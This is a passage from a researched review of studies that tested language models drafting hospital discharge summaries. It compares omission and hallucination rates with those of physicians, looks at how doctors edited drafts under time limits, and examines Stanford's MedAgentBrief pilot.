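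Physicians' summaries ranged from 40 to 966 words, presumably in part because some stays are much more complicated than others, while GPT-4o's ranged only from 68 to 176. The tool allowed up to 4,096 tokens of output, so no technical limit kept the text short, although its instructions told the model to leave out routine and non-critical details. Because even the most complicated stays got at most 176 words from the model, omissions are probably most likely in those cases, where they also matter most, but Mehri and colleagues report no analysis by complexity that would confirm this.

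Twenty of the model's summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these lacked the clinical course, the account of what happened during the stay, which is the main thing the tool is supposed to write. Nine lacked the management plan, seven lacked additional diagnostic tests, and five each lacked the diagnosis, the treatment and the medication. The hospital discharged 1,065 patients that week, so at the same rate about 70 summaries a week would be this incomplete if nobody edited them. In the hospital's current system, physicians must review and edit every draft.

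### What raters cannot judge without the chart

The Groningen raters didn't have the patients' charts, so their correctness scores measured how plausible and consistent a summary was, which is a much weaker test than whether it was true. For example, a summary might report seven days of antibiotics when the patient received five, or mention a visit from a cardiologist who never came. Both statements would be plausible in an ordinary hospital stay, but a reviewer with the chart could find the mistake.

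Omissions were somewhat easier to notice. A missing event can leave an obvious gap, such as an operation with no reason given for it. The raters also saw both versions, so they could notice when one left out an event that the other mentioned. This may be why the model and the physicians scored differently on completeness but not on correctness. But the raters couldn't detect an event missing from both versions, or look up which version was right when the two disagreed about a fact.

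Mehri and colleagues report that the raters identified no hallucinations in the model's 292 summaries. The San Francisco hospitalists, who had the notes, found 23 hallucinations in 100 narratives by GPT-4 Turbo. At that rate, the Groningen summaries would have contained about 67. The true number could well be lower, because GPT-4o may hallucinate less than GPT-4 Turbo and the tool's instructions discouraged unsupported inferences. But a count of zero more likely reflects what the raters were able to see. They may also have missed errors in the physicians' letters, so it is hard to say whether this limitation favored the model or the physicians.

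Mehri and colleagues defend this design by pointing out that doctors in primary care often read summaries without access to the hospital's chart. That is a good reason to ask such readers whether a summary is clear and useful, but not to rely on them to find mistakes, because a reader who can't recognize a false statement will act on it. Errors that look plausible are the most likely to go unnoticed by the family doctor and the hardest to count with this method.

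The scores also clustered near the top of the scale, with a median total of 14 out of 15 for both versions. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that an adequate summary and an excellent one could easily receive the same marks. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the two versions were equally good. The raters agreed closely, at 0.87 for the model's totals, where 1 is perfect, but two raters who give almost everything a 4 or 5 will agree whether or not they can tell good summaries from bad ones.

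The comparison may also suffer from selection bias, because only 300 of the 1,065 patients discharged that week had a finalized physician's letter, and the team could not check whether they were typical. The tool failed to generate a summary for six of the 300, and the scores exclude those failures.

### A Spanish evaluation favored the model

*Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues, 2026) reported a more favorable result with a newer model, GPT-4.1. Ten primary care physicians compared the model's reports with physicians' reports for 120 patients at a hospital in Granollers, near Barcelona. The model's reports received a mean score of 8.14 out of 10, and the physicians' reports received 7.30. Seven of the ten rated the model's reports higher on average.

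This study's design was weaker than those in San Francisco and Groningen. The raters could see from labels which report came from the model, although Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues concede that this would have been easy to hide. One physician rated each case, and the paper describes no check of either report against the chart. Some authors are affiliated with INNEX, which developed the tool with the hospital, though the raters had no ties to the company or the hospital. The size of the model's lead is therefore uncertain.

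Still, the result is relevant to whether models must omit more than physicians do. The Granollers tool prompted GPT-4.1 to follow the hospital's template, and the raters scored each report on 13 items, most of them standard sections of such a report. The model's largest advantage was in family history, where it averaged 1.88 out of 3 and the physicians averaged 1.28. It also did better at ranking the main diagnosis and listing the secondary ones. A model given a list of headings is less likely to skip a section than one asked only to summarize, and raters who score section by section will give it higher scores for that.

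But filling every section carries a risk. The physicians' reports were significantly better only on allergies (2.69 against 2.46). The model tended to use stock phrases that did not make clear whether anyone had verified that the patient had no allergies. If a summary says that a patient has no known allergies, the next doctor may assume that someone asked, even if the chart didn't mention allergies, whereas an empty field would have prompted the doctor to ask. Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues recommend taking allergies from a verified field in the record, or marking them as awaiting a physician's confirmation.

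### A small British test with access to the notes

In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. The 52 patients stayed in hospital for an average of 15 days, longer than those in the San Francisco study. The four junior doctors who reviewed the summaries had access to the notes, but they did not rate physicians' summaries for comparison.

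The team set aside nine cases for the final test. The doctors would have signed three of those summaries unchanged and five after minor changes, and they rejected one. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate is 2% to 43%. A signature after minor changes also depends on the doctor finding what needs to change. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) notes that invented statements remained in another hospital's drafts even after doctors had edited them.

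Rejections fell from 47% to 18% between two rounds of development, but much of that drop could have come from a new answer choice. In the first round, doctors could only accept or reject a summary. Before the second, the team added the answer "yes, with minor changes", revised the instructions, and removed less useful notes from the input. The share of summaries doctors would sign without changes barely moved, from 53% to 54%.

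### Plans were a recurring weak point

In the older emergency study by Williams, Bains and colleagues, 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained hallucinations and 47% had omissions. Besides the filled-in blanks, many of the hallucinations were standard advice about follow-up or when to return to the hospital, which often suited the patient but was not in the note. Excluding both kinds of hallucination raises the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%.

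The later hospital study suggests how the balance changes when a model has to summarize a whole stay instead of a single note:

| Errors in 100 summaries | One emergency note, GPT-4 | Whole hospital stay, GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions | 64 | 175 |
| Inaccuracies | 10 | 93 |
| Hallucinations | 48 | 23 |

The studies used different models and different rules for combining reviewers' findings, so the table cannot isolate the effect of a longer record. The direction of the difference still makes sense, because a stay of several days produces more facts to leave out and more outdated statements to mistake for current ones.

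In the emergency summaries, inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the plan. In the second round of development, the London doctors judged the account of the stay accurate in 35 of 37 cases, but the plan and requested actions accurate in 29 of 39. These results and the missing plans in Groningen suggest that models had particular trouble with instructions for the next doctor.

Carenzo and colleagues attribute this partly to the patient record. Doctors rarely chart when they complete a task, so a model has to infer which tasks are still open. If a doctor requests a heart scan in Tuesday's note and no later note mentions it, the scan may be done, pending or no longer necessary. Specialists can also leave conflicting plans, as when the kidney team and the heart team recommend different treatments. In three of the nine test cases, the reviewing doctors said that the notes didn't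 contain enough information and that they would have to ask the team that treated the patient.

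## Doctors correcting drafts under time limits

The San Francisco and Groningen comparisons scored unedited drafts. A hospital doctor is supposed to correct a draft before signing it, so the quality of the final letter also depends on what a busy doctor notices. A team at NYU Langone Health in New York tested this correction step in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, August 2025).

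### Ten minutes for the chart and three for the text

The team randomly selected 100 general medicine stays of four to eight days from December 2023. Each stay had two hospital courses. Clinicians wrote one as a running summary during the stay and were expected to tidy it up by discharge. A tool that Epic had built into the hospital's record system generated the other, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

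Ten residents, doctors still in training, volunteered as editors. A resident read a patient's chart, without the discharge narrative, for 10 minutes and then had 3 minutes to improve each text. The texts came in random order, and the residents were not told which one a model had written.

The doctors edited toward a standard written by a panel of eight physicians. William Small told Becker's Hospital Review, in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, that the team had searched the literature for an agreed definition of a good hospital course and found none. Under the standard, a hospital course should be complete, concise, cohesive and confabulation-free. A complete one covers how the patient first presented, the treatment in hospital and the patient's state at discharge. A concise one leaves out irrelevant detail, and a cohesive one tells an easily followed story that shows the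 doctors' reasoning. A confabulation-free one contains no hallucinations or inaccuracies.

Three attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, tried the standard on 24 hospital courses. They agreed well on the first three qualities, with reliability scores of 0.76 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The team did not test agreement on confabulations, which matter most for safety, because it expected very few.

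Eight hospitalists who had never seen the standard then compared the edited versions. Two of them judged each pair, also after 10 minutes with the chart and without knowing the authorship, for a total of 200 evaluations.

### How percentage edited works

The main measure, percentage edited, is the number of single-character changes between the original and edited texts divided by the length of the longer text. If a resident makes 600 such changes to a 1,900-character draft and shortens it to 1,700 characters, the percentage edited is 600 ÷ 1,900, or 32%.

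Residents edited the model's drafts less than the physicians' texts:

| Mean per hospital course | Model's draft | Physicians' text | P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage edited | 31.5% | 44.8% | <.001 |
| Characters changed | 617 | 782 | .63 |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 | <.001 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 | .99 |

The percentage needed to correct for length because the model's drafts were longer, averaging 282 words against 226. Dividing the average number of changes by the average percentage suggests that the model's drafts were very roughly 1,960 characters long and the physicians' 1,750. If the model's drafts had also been 1,750 characters long, the 617 changes to them would have come to about 35%, so the length correction explains perhaps 4 of the 13 percentage points between the two.

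The remaining gap is less certain than the P value for the percentage suggests. On average, residents changed 21% fewer characters in the model's drafts than in physicians' texts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test compared ranks, which limits the influence of extreme cases, so a minority of physicians' texts that needed heavy rewriting may account for much of the difference in averages.

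Many of the physicians' hospital courses were probably too short. They varied far more in length than the model's, and residents added 82% more characters to them than to the model's while removing about the same number from each. The formula gives a high percentage when an editor fills in a sparse text. If a resident adds 1,200 characters to a 300-character entry, bringing it to 1,500, the percentage edited is 80%, even if every word of the original was correct.

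Small and colleagues also estimated how much the editing changed each text's meaning, using the kind of numerical comparison that proved misleading in the San Francisco study. The change was 2.4% for the model's drafts and 4.9% for the physicians' texts, but these percentages have no obvious clinical meaning.

The experiment also does not show that the model saved time. Every text had the same three-minute limit, and the number of changes a resident made does not measure how long the work took, because a resident can spend a minute checking a dose and change nothing.

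### More complete, with more false statements

When hospitalists compared the edited versions, judging one slightly better counted as 5 points and judging it significantly better counted as 10. A positive average means that they preferred the version that began as the model's draft.

| Quality | Mean difference (−10 to 10) | P value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | +3.00 | <.001 |
| Concise | −1.02 | .20 |
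| Cohesive | +0.70 | .60 |
| Confabulation-free | −0.98 | .002 |

The San Francisco and NYU Langone studies measured completeness differently, which may explain why the model's versions scored higher at NYU Langone while GPT-4 Turbo omitted about twice as much as physicians in San Francisco. San Francisco reviewers counted individual omissions, while the NYU Langone hospitalists judged whether a text gave a thorough account of the presentation, treatment and outcome. A text can cover all three and still omit a detail such as a heart murmur. According to Small and colleagues, the model's versions scored higher because they included those parts more consistently.

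The model also had the advantage of instructions that seven specialists had spent six weeks refining to match the standard. The physicians had written their texts during ordinary work, before the team developed the standard to assess the tool, so some of the additional editing of their texts may reflect a change in house style.

The hospitalists saw no difference in confabulations in 129 of the 200 evaluations. They preferred the physician's version in 52 and the model's in 19. The researchers treated all 200 evaluations as independent, although two people had judged each pair, so the published P value is probably too small. But a split of 52 to 19 is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

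In 43 of the 52, the physician's version was rated only slightly better, and Small and colleagues infer that most of the model's confabulations were minor. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a hospitalist might choose "slightly better" when the other version has one false sentence, even if that sentence is about a blood thinner. The study did not score potential harm.

### Why a lightly edited draft may still be wrong

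The simplest interpretation of the editing result is that the model wrote better drafts, which needed less correction. The ratings partly support this, since the edited versions were rated about equal overall and the model's were rated more complete. But the confabulation result suggests that some of the difference may be due to residents missing errors.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one possible reason. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

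Those radiologists believed that a machine was advising them. If the blinding worked, the residents at NYU Langone did not know that a model was involved, so trust in AI cannot explain what they missed. Small and colleagues acknowledge that some residents may have recognized the model's style, but it isn't clear whether that would have made them more trusting or more suspicious.

Fluent writing could mislead even an editor who has no such trust. In a physician's text, a broken sentence or a paragraph copied from an earlier day may be a sign that the writer was in a hurry and that the facts need checking. A model's prose gives no such sign. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a study of clinicians who use these tools, points out that it is fluent whether or not it is correct. Small told Becker's Hospital Review that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct".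 This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent text makes automation bias more likely.

The result could arise without any bias if the model's drafts started with more errors. Suppose the model's draft starts with four false statements and the physician's text with two, and a resident catches half of the errors in each. The edited versions would then contain two errors and one, even though the resident was equally careful with both. The hospitalists rated only the edited versions, so nobody knows how many errors each text started with, how many the residents removed, or whether they introduced new ones. A future study could settle this by having reviewers score the texts before and after editing, or by planting the same errors in both kinds of text and counting how many the editors find.

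In a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, Subramanian and Rosner write that a realistic test needs some time pressure, but they suspect that 10 minutes with an unfamiliar patient's chart was too little for residents to catch subtle errors. A doctor who has treated a patient all week would know at once whether a scan came before or after an operation, while a resident new to the case would have to look it up. The experiment may therefore overstate how many errors remain when the treating doctor edits the draft. It more closely resembles a doctor discharging a patient whom a colleague looked after until the day before.

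Both kinds of text received the same short review, so the time limit alone can't explain why more confabulations remained in the model's. It could have widened the gap if the model's errors were harder to spot. The hospitalists had the same 10 minutes and didn't know the charts, so they probably missed errors too.

### A summary built from summaries

In group discussions, the hospitalists attributed many of the model's confabulations to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order. The ordering errors had a technical cause. The models of 2023 could not read all the notes from a stay at once, so the tool condensed them in stages:

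1. GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized each eligible note longer than 500 characters.
2. GPT-4 combined the note summaries into one summary for each day.
3. GPT-4 compared consecutive days and wrote down what had changed.
4. The final prompt turned the summarized admission note, the first day's summary and the list of daily changes into a hospital course.

When the material was too long for GPT-4, the tool used a version with a larger context window.

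A summary can put real events in the wrong order. In an invented example, a doctor writes on Wednesday that "yesterday's CT showed an abscess, drained overnight". The summary of that note drops "yesterday's" and lists both the CT scan and the drainage under Wednesday. The comparison with Tuesday then presents both as new, and the hospital course may say that the doctors drained the abscess and then confirmed it with a scan. Because both events happened, a resident with three minutes would have to open the notes for two different days to see that the order is wrong. Coding agents that compact their history face a similar risk when they summarize an earlier summary.

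According to Small and colleagues, the workaround often caused errors of chronology, and newer models no longer need it because they have longer context windows. That removes one source of these errors, but probably not all. In the emergency study by Golchini and colleagues, GPT-4o still sometimes assigned old findings to the current visit. Even when a model is given every note, it can assign the wrong date to a copied paragraph that says "today".

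### Links from the draft to the chart

After the experiment, NYU Langone and Epic changed the tool so that each fact in a draft links to the clinical note it came from. An editor who doubts a sentence can open its source without searching the chart. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the hospital also planned to teach clinicians what kinds of errors the tool makes, and to run a randomized trial in which only some clinicians would have the tool.

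Links should help most with hallucinations, since a statement with no basis in the chart will have no source or one that doesn't support it. They are less useful for the errors of sequence that the hospitalists noticed, because each event can have a source in the chart even if the draft puts them in the wrong order. They don't help with omissions, because a missing fact has no link. And if a doctor has copied a mistake from one note to the next, the link will lead to a note that contains the same mistake.

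There is little evidence yet on how doctors use such references. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure, some with the chart alone and some with a model's summary as well. The summary listed its source notes at the bottom. Physicians particularly valued these references for checking, but access to the summary did not significantly change their speed (9.5 minutes against 10.3) or accuracy (86.7% against 88.1%).

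When they had a summary, the physicians relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. Their accuracy didn't suffer, so this may have been a sensible use of time. But it suggests that doctors will often trust a summary without checking its sources, even when they are at hand. The study had no group with an unreferenced summary, so it can't show what the references contributed. Several physicians found it inconvenient to scroll to the bottom for the references, and links beside each fact might get more use.

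### Half the writing time in Seoul

The NYU Langone hospitalists never saw an unedited draft, but *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared drafts before and after editing. The study tested a system at a 2,400-bed hospital in Seoul. The system used Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta that the team had trained further on medical text and on 592 of the hospital's own emergency cases. The hospital could run it on site, so patient data never had to leave.

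Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for the same 50 cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for those cases, in a new order. Three other emergency physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how they had been produced.

| | Manual note | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
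| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |
| Median writing time | 69.5 seconds | – | 32.0 seconds |

The edited drafts scored higher than the manual notes on every quality but lower than the unedited drafts on completeness and correctness. The doctors had made the drafts more concise and apparently cut some useful content. For patients who had needed a specialist's opinion, raters found the unedited drafts more useful than the edited ones.

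These differences are small and uncertain. Each rater saw the same 50 drafts six times, once beside each physician's notes, and may have begun to recognize them. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, the edited drafts still scored significantly higher than the manual notes on usefulness, but no longer on the other three qualities. Edited and unedited drafts differed significantly only in conciseness. This analysis used a sixth of the ratings, so it may have missed real differences.

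The reported time saving is probably too large as well. Every physician wrote the notes by hand before editing the drafts, so they already knew each case by then. The study had no comparison group that wrote all the notes by hand twice, which would have shown how much of the saving came from familiarity.

For five of the six doctors, the edited notes shared more wording with the model's drafts than with the notes the same doctors had written an hour earlier. Editing was fast largely because the doctors kept most of each draft, and a doctor who finishes in about half a minute has little time to compare a draft with the chart.

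An audit of all 50 drafts found omissions in only six and an invented statement in only one, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the statement, but the least experienced left it in. One invented statement is not enough to establish a detection rate, but the pattern resembles the radiologists' results, in which wrong suggestions had less effect on those with more experience.

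For the omissions, the researchers checked the manual notes and found the same item missing from 21 of 36. They conclude that these items mattered little, but the count shows only that doctors often leave them out, and the next doctor may still need them. The audit also doesn't report how many physicians restored a missing item while editing, which would have been the more useful test.

Lee, Song and colleagues' *Shifts in emergency physicians' attitudes toward large language model-based documentation* reports a follow-up survey of eight emergency doctors. Their concerns about using a model fell significantly once they began using it and remained low after five weeks. The doctors may have learned that the drafts were reliable, or they may have become less watchful, and a survey of attitudes can't show which.

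### A randomized trial in Kyoto found no clear time saving

Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, avoided the problem of repeated cases by randomly assigning eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital either to edit drafts or to write from scratch. Seventeen doctors completed the trial in early 2025. They prepared a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six simulated patients. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, generated the drafts.

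| Overall quality out of 10 | Written by hand | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discharge summary | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

Here, editing improved the drafts considerably. The edited versions also scored higher than the handwritten ones, but in the main analysis this difference was statistically significant only for referral letters. Doctors who edited drafts finished discharge summaries about 59 seconds faster and referral letters about 53 seconds slower, though neither difference was significant. Takayama and colleagues suggest that referral letters vary more from doctor to doctor, so a draft from a fixed template takes more work to adapt.

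The results may differ from Seoul's because of the quality of the drafts and the time doctors spent editing them. Gemini's drafts in Kyoto scored below the doctors' own work, which left more to improve, and doctors spent roughly six and a half minutes editing each discharge summary. The Seoul drafts already scored above the manual notes, and physicians spent half a minute on each draft. The exact Kyoto scores are less reliable than the general pattern because only one specialist rated each case, and two of the five raters had also written the simulated records.

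How doctors make their corrections may matter too. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 patients' questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by editing a model's draft directly and sometimes by telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. Much of the editing adapted generally accurate answers to local practice and to what patients expected. Judged by the number of changed characters, such drafts would seem heavily corrected even where they had contained no mistake.

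## Drafts in daily hospital use

In August 2025, Stanford Health Care began sending doctors drafts about patients they were treating. The doctors were free to ignore them. The editing experiments, by contrast, had relied on time limits, unfamiliar charts or simulated patients. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, the pilot involved 11 hospitalists in a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital in California. The tool, MedAgentBrief, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and wrote a new hospital course for each patient every night. Doctors found the latest version in their email each morning.

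Over ten weeks the tool produced 1,274 drafts. The unit discharged 384 patients, and doctors used text from the drafts in 219 of the final summaries (57%). That figure doesn't show how much of each draft they kept. The team published its results in May 2026.

### How MedAgentBrief builds a summary

Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe a process with three steps:

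1. The model writes a first draft from only two documents, the admission note and the latest progress note, which is a doctor's daily entry in the chart.
2. It works through the remaining progress notes in date order. For each one, it picks out important information, adds it to the summary and tags the new statement with the note it came from.
3. It checks the summary for statements that the notes don't support and tries to correct them. The program then turns the tags into links to the source notes.

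MedAgentBrief drafts a one-line description of the patient, a short narrative of the stay and an entry for each medical problem. It works directly from each progress note, whereas the NYU Langone tool built its hospital course from summaries of notes.

Before the pilot, the team compared this process with giving a model all the notes at once and asking for a summary. The longer process captured more of the important facts with every model tested, but it cost more and took longer. With GPT-4o, the share of important facts in the summary rose from 48% to 65%. The final check covers only unsupported statements, so it does not restore facts that the first two steps miss.

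### How MedFactEval checks for key facts

Those percentages come from MedFactEval, a companion method for testing whether a summary contains what a doctor considers essential. A senior physician reads the discharge summary that a doctor wrote and chooses three key facts, with optional suggestions from a language model. Ten other models then vote on whether the draft includes each fact, and the majority decides. A second vote determines whether the draft contradicts the fact.

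To test the method, Grolleau and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with the majority vote of seven physicians on 90 key facts from 30 patients. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The ten models scored 0.81 on drafts by the GPT-4o version, while individual physicians averaged 0.67 against their colleagues' majority. These scores correct for chance agreement. For example, if both sides judged 65% of the facts to be present, they would agree on 54.5% of the facts by chance (0.65² + 0.35²), and scores of 0.81 and 0.67 would mean agreement on about 91% and 85% of the facts.

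The models may not be better judges than one physician, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.29. The study was designed only to show that they were not worse by more than 0.10. For drafts by a second version that used DeepSeek-R1, the evidence for this is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a P value below .001, but the confidence interval extends to −0.11, past the 0.10 limit, and implies a P value of roughly .03 or .04.

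The drafts also contradicted 10% to 25% of the key facts by this measure, depending on the system. In one case a patient had switched from one blood thinner, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban, but the draft described apixaban as a new treatment. The next doctor would not learn that the patient had already been taking a blood thinner, or why the hospital changed it.

MedFactEval can find only the omissions that a physician thought to look for. Of the 90 key facts in the test, Grolleau and colleagues classed 46 as diagnoses, 36 as changes in treatment and five as follow-up actions. The test therefore barely covered instructions for the next doctor, a recurring weak point in earlier studies. The key facts come from a finished discharge summary, so they cannot include an event that its author forgot. Some key facts may also have been missing from the notes the model received.

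The researchers planned to use the method to monitor the pilot live, with doctors naming a few critical facts for each patient. But the safety results they reported are based on the doctors' own feedback.

### What the doctors reported

Doctors who gave feedback on 100 summaries reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also found more omissions than hallucinations. Ten physicians commented on 147 chart summaries and noted 46 omissions and five hallucinations.

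Some of the omissions at Stanford occurred because the model lacked the information. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) lists events that happened after the overnight draft, and laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. A later draft or a wider search of the chart could fix these omissions. In other cases, the model had the information but did not treat it as important.

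The true omission rate may well be higher than 25%. In the earlier test, the GPT-4o version missed 35% of key facts, or about one of the three for the average patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a stronger model and probably missed fewer, but the doctors in the pilot had to notice gaps while finishing a patient's paperwork, without a list of facts chosen in advance to check each draft against.

The feedback was also mostly about drafts that doctors had used. It covered 88 of those 219 drafts (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use (7%). If doctors rejected some drafts because of errors, those errors are underrepresented in the feedback.

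Doctors also rated the harm that each draft could cause if it went out unedited. Stanford University's news report gives 88 summaries with no potential for harm and 21 with potential for mild harm. With the one rated for moderate harm, that makes 110 ratings for 100 summaries. The team's own breakdown adds up, with 11 in the mild group:

| Rating of the unedited draft | Summaries |
| --- | --- |
| No potential for harm | 88 |
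| Mild harm, unlikely | 9 |
| Mild harm, likely or extremely likely | 2 |
| Moderate harm, likely | 1 |
| Severe harm | 0 |

The draft rated for moderate harm reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and that the oral drug was meant to prevent an unrelated condition. A reader would naturally have assumed that the oral drug continued the original treatment. Two independent investigators judged that the draft posed no risk, but like the draft about the blood thinners, it omitted the reason for a change of drug.

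### Diagnoses that were still open

TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the paper on what the drafts tended to leave out. Some lacked discharge plans for chronic conditions that had hardly changed, and others mentioned a detail without enough emphasis. Drafts also did not fully convey "diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses", which is potentially the most serious omission for the person receiving the summary.

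Suppose a patient arrives short of breath, and the doctors treat both pneumonia and heart failure because they can't tell which is the cause. The patient improves. The last progress note reads "probable pneumonia, heart failure not excluded, outpatient heart ultrasound". A language model then drafts a summary stating that the patient came in with pneumonia and recovered on antibiotics and a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. Little of this is clearly false, but if the breathlessness returns a month later, a family doctor who relies on the summary may prescribe more antibiotics and would have no reason to ask what happened to the ultrasound. The summary should have named the other possible diagnosis, the evidence for it and the test that would settle the question.

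TechTarget gives no separate count for this omission, and its cause is uncertain. The format may contribute, since a list with one entry per diagnosis has no obvious place to note doubt about which of two diagnoses is correct. Doctors also express doubt in a few words, such as "probable" or "not excluded", which a model can easily drop when it shortens a sentence. In some cases the doctors may have left their doubts out of the chart.

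Checks for false statements will rarely catch the problem. MedFactEval might not catch it either, because a draft that mentions pneumonia would pass a check for the key fact "treated for pneumonia". A physician would have to choose the uncertainty as a key fact.

The paper says that the omissions were identifiable during review and did not alter immediate management. The first claim is partly circular, because the pilot could count only the omissions that a reviewing doctor identified. The second concerns decisions in the hospital, but an open diagnosis may matter weeks later and to someone else.

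If a draft leaves out doubt about a diagnosis, the treating doctor may be able to restore it from memory. But April Liang, a Stanford hospitalist and an author of the paper, told the university that she found the drafts most helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge. In one such case, the draft included an anemia that she had not been fully aware of and that the patient's family doctor needed to know about. If the draft had presented a disputed diagnosis as settled, a doctor new to the patient would have struggled to notice.

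### Burnout fell, but time savings were small

Ten of the 11 doctors completed surveys before and after the pilot. Their mean burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 (P = .03). According to epocrates, the standard cutoff for clinically significant burnout is 1.33, so the mean went from above the cutoff to below it. Two doctors' burnout scores rose. Mean cognitive burden fell from 57.5 to 52.3 out of 100, which could be due to chance. It rose for three doctors.

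Time savings were less clear. Seven doctors had usable records from before the pilot. Median time per discharge summary fell for five of them and rose for two. The largest drop, from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, was not statistically significant. TechTarget mistakenly describes this 2.9-minute saving as the average.

Doctors believed they had saved much more, with nearly a third estimating over 15 minutes per summary. The researchers think revising a draft simply felt easier than writing from scratch. Part of the gap could also be because the logs covered only time spent in the discharge summary itself. If a draft spared a doctor half an hour of searching through old notes, that saving would be largely absent from the logs, as would time spent reading the draft in an email.

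### What a pilot without a control group can establish

The pilot showed that hospitalists will use such drafts voluntarily. It also revealed problems that a laboratory test might have missed, such as the nightly draft leaving out events that happen after it is written. Stanford University reports that the tool stayed in routine use for another six months, until the hospital switched it off in April 2026 ahead of a similar tool from its record supplier. This continued use is good evidence that doctors found it convenient.

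The pilot is much weaker evidence that the tool reduced burnout. The doctors knew they were testing something meant to help them, and their workload may have changed between the two surveys. If they were unusually tired before the pilot, their scores would probably have improved anyway. A control group on the same unit would have helped separate these effects from the tool's.

The safety ratings have different weaknesses. Nobody rated the doctors' own summaries the same way, so the pilot can't show whether the drafts were more or less safe than ordinary practice. The blinded reviewers in San Francisco found far more omissions in an older model's narratives, which suggests how much a busy user could overlook. Even if Stanford's doctors had missed nothing, finding no severe harm in 100 drafts would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

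Users can also like a tool that makes frequent mistakes. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, describes a tool for rehabilitation discharge summaries. The tool cut median completion time from 23 minutes to 10 and scored well for usability, but when reviewers checked 11 of its summaries for safety, nine contained at least one error that a therapist needed to verify.

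### A randomized trial that measures writing time

The University of Pennsylvania's SHIFT trial tests drafts of the notes hospitalists leave at the end of a rotation. It has a control group, which Stanford's pilot lacked, and a planned size of about 120 rotations.

The trial's main outcome is writing time, and it also measures documentation burden and work exhaustion. The University of Pennsylvania lists no outcome that counts errors or omissions, or that follows patients. The only measure of how useful a note is to the receiving doctors is their own rating. According to a copy of the trial's registration at Syfrah (2025), they rate the notes within three days of taking over. That should be long enough to discover some of what a note left out, but a single rating will not show whether the omission led to a delay or a repeated test.

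The software measures writing time from the first edit to the last for each patient, up to 30 minutes, over the final three days of the rotation. This could miss some of the time spent checking drafts. If a doctor spends four minutes comparing a draft with the chart and then makes one quick correction, the software might record almost no time, depending on whether it counts the draft's creation as an edit. A shorter writing time in the group with drafts could therefore reflect less typing, less checking or both.

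The model also receives only part of the chart: the latest progress note, or the admission note if there is none, and specialists' notes from the previous 72 hours. If a patient has been in the hospital for two weeks, a treatment that failed in the first week will appear in the draft only if one of these notes mentions it.

When the University of Pennsylvania announced the project in January 2025, its aims included better communication and less work for doctors. The trial is designed mainly to test whether doctors' work decreases. Syfrah listed the trial as still recruiting in April 2026, with completion planned for July. The university does not appear to have published results yet.

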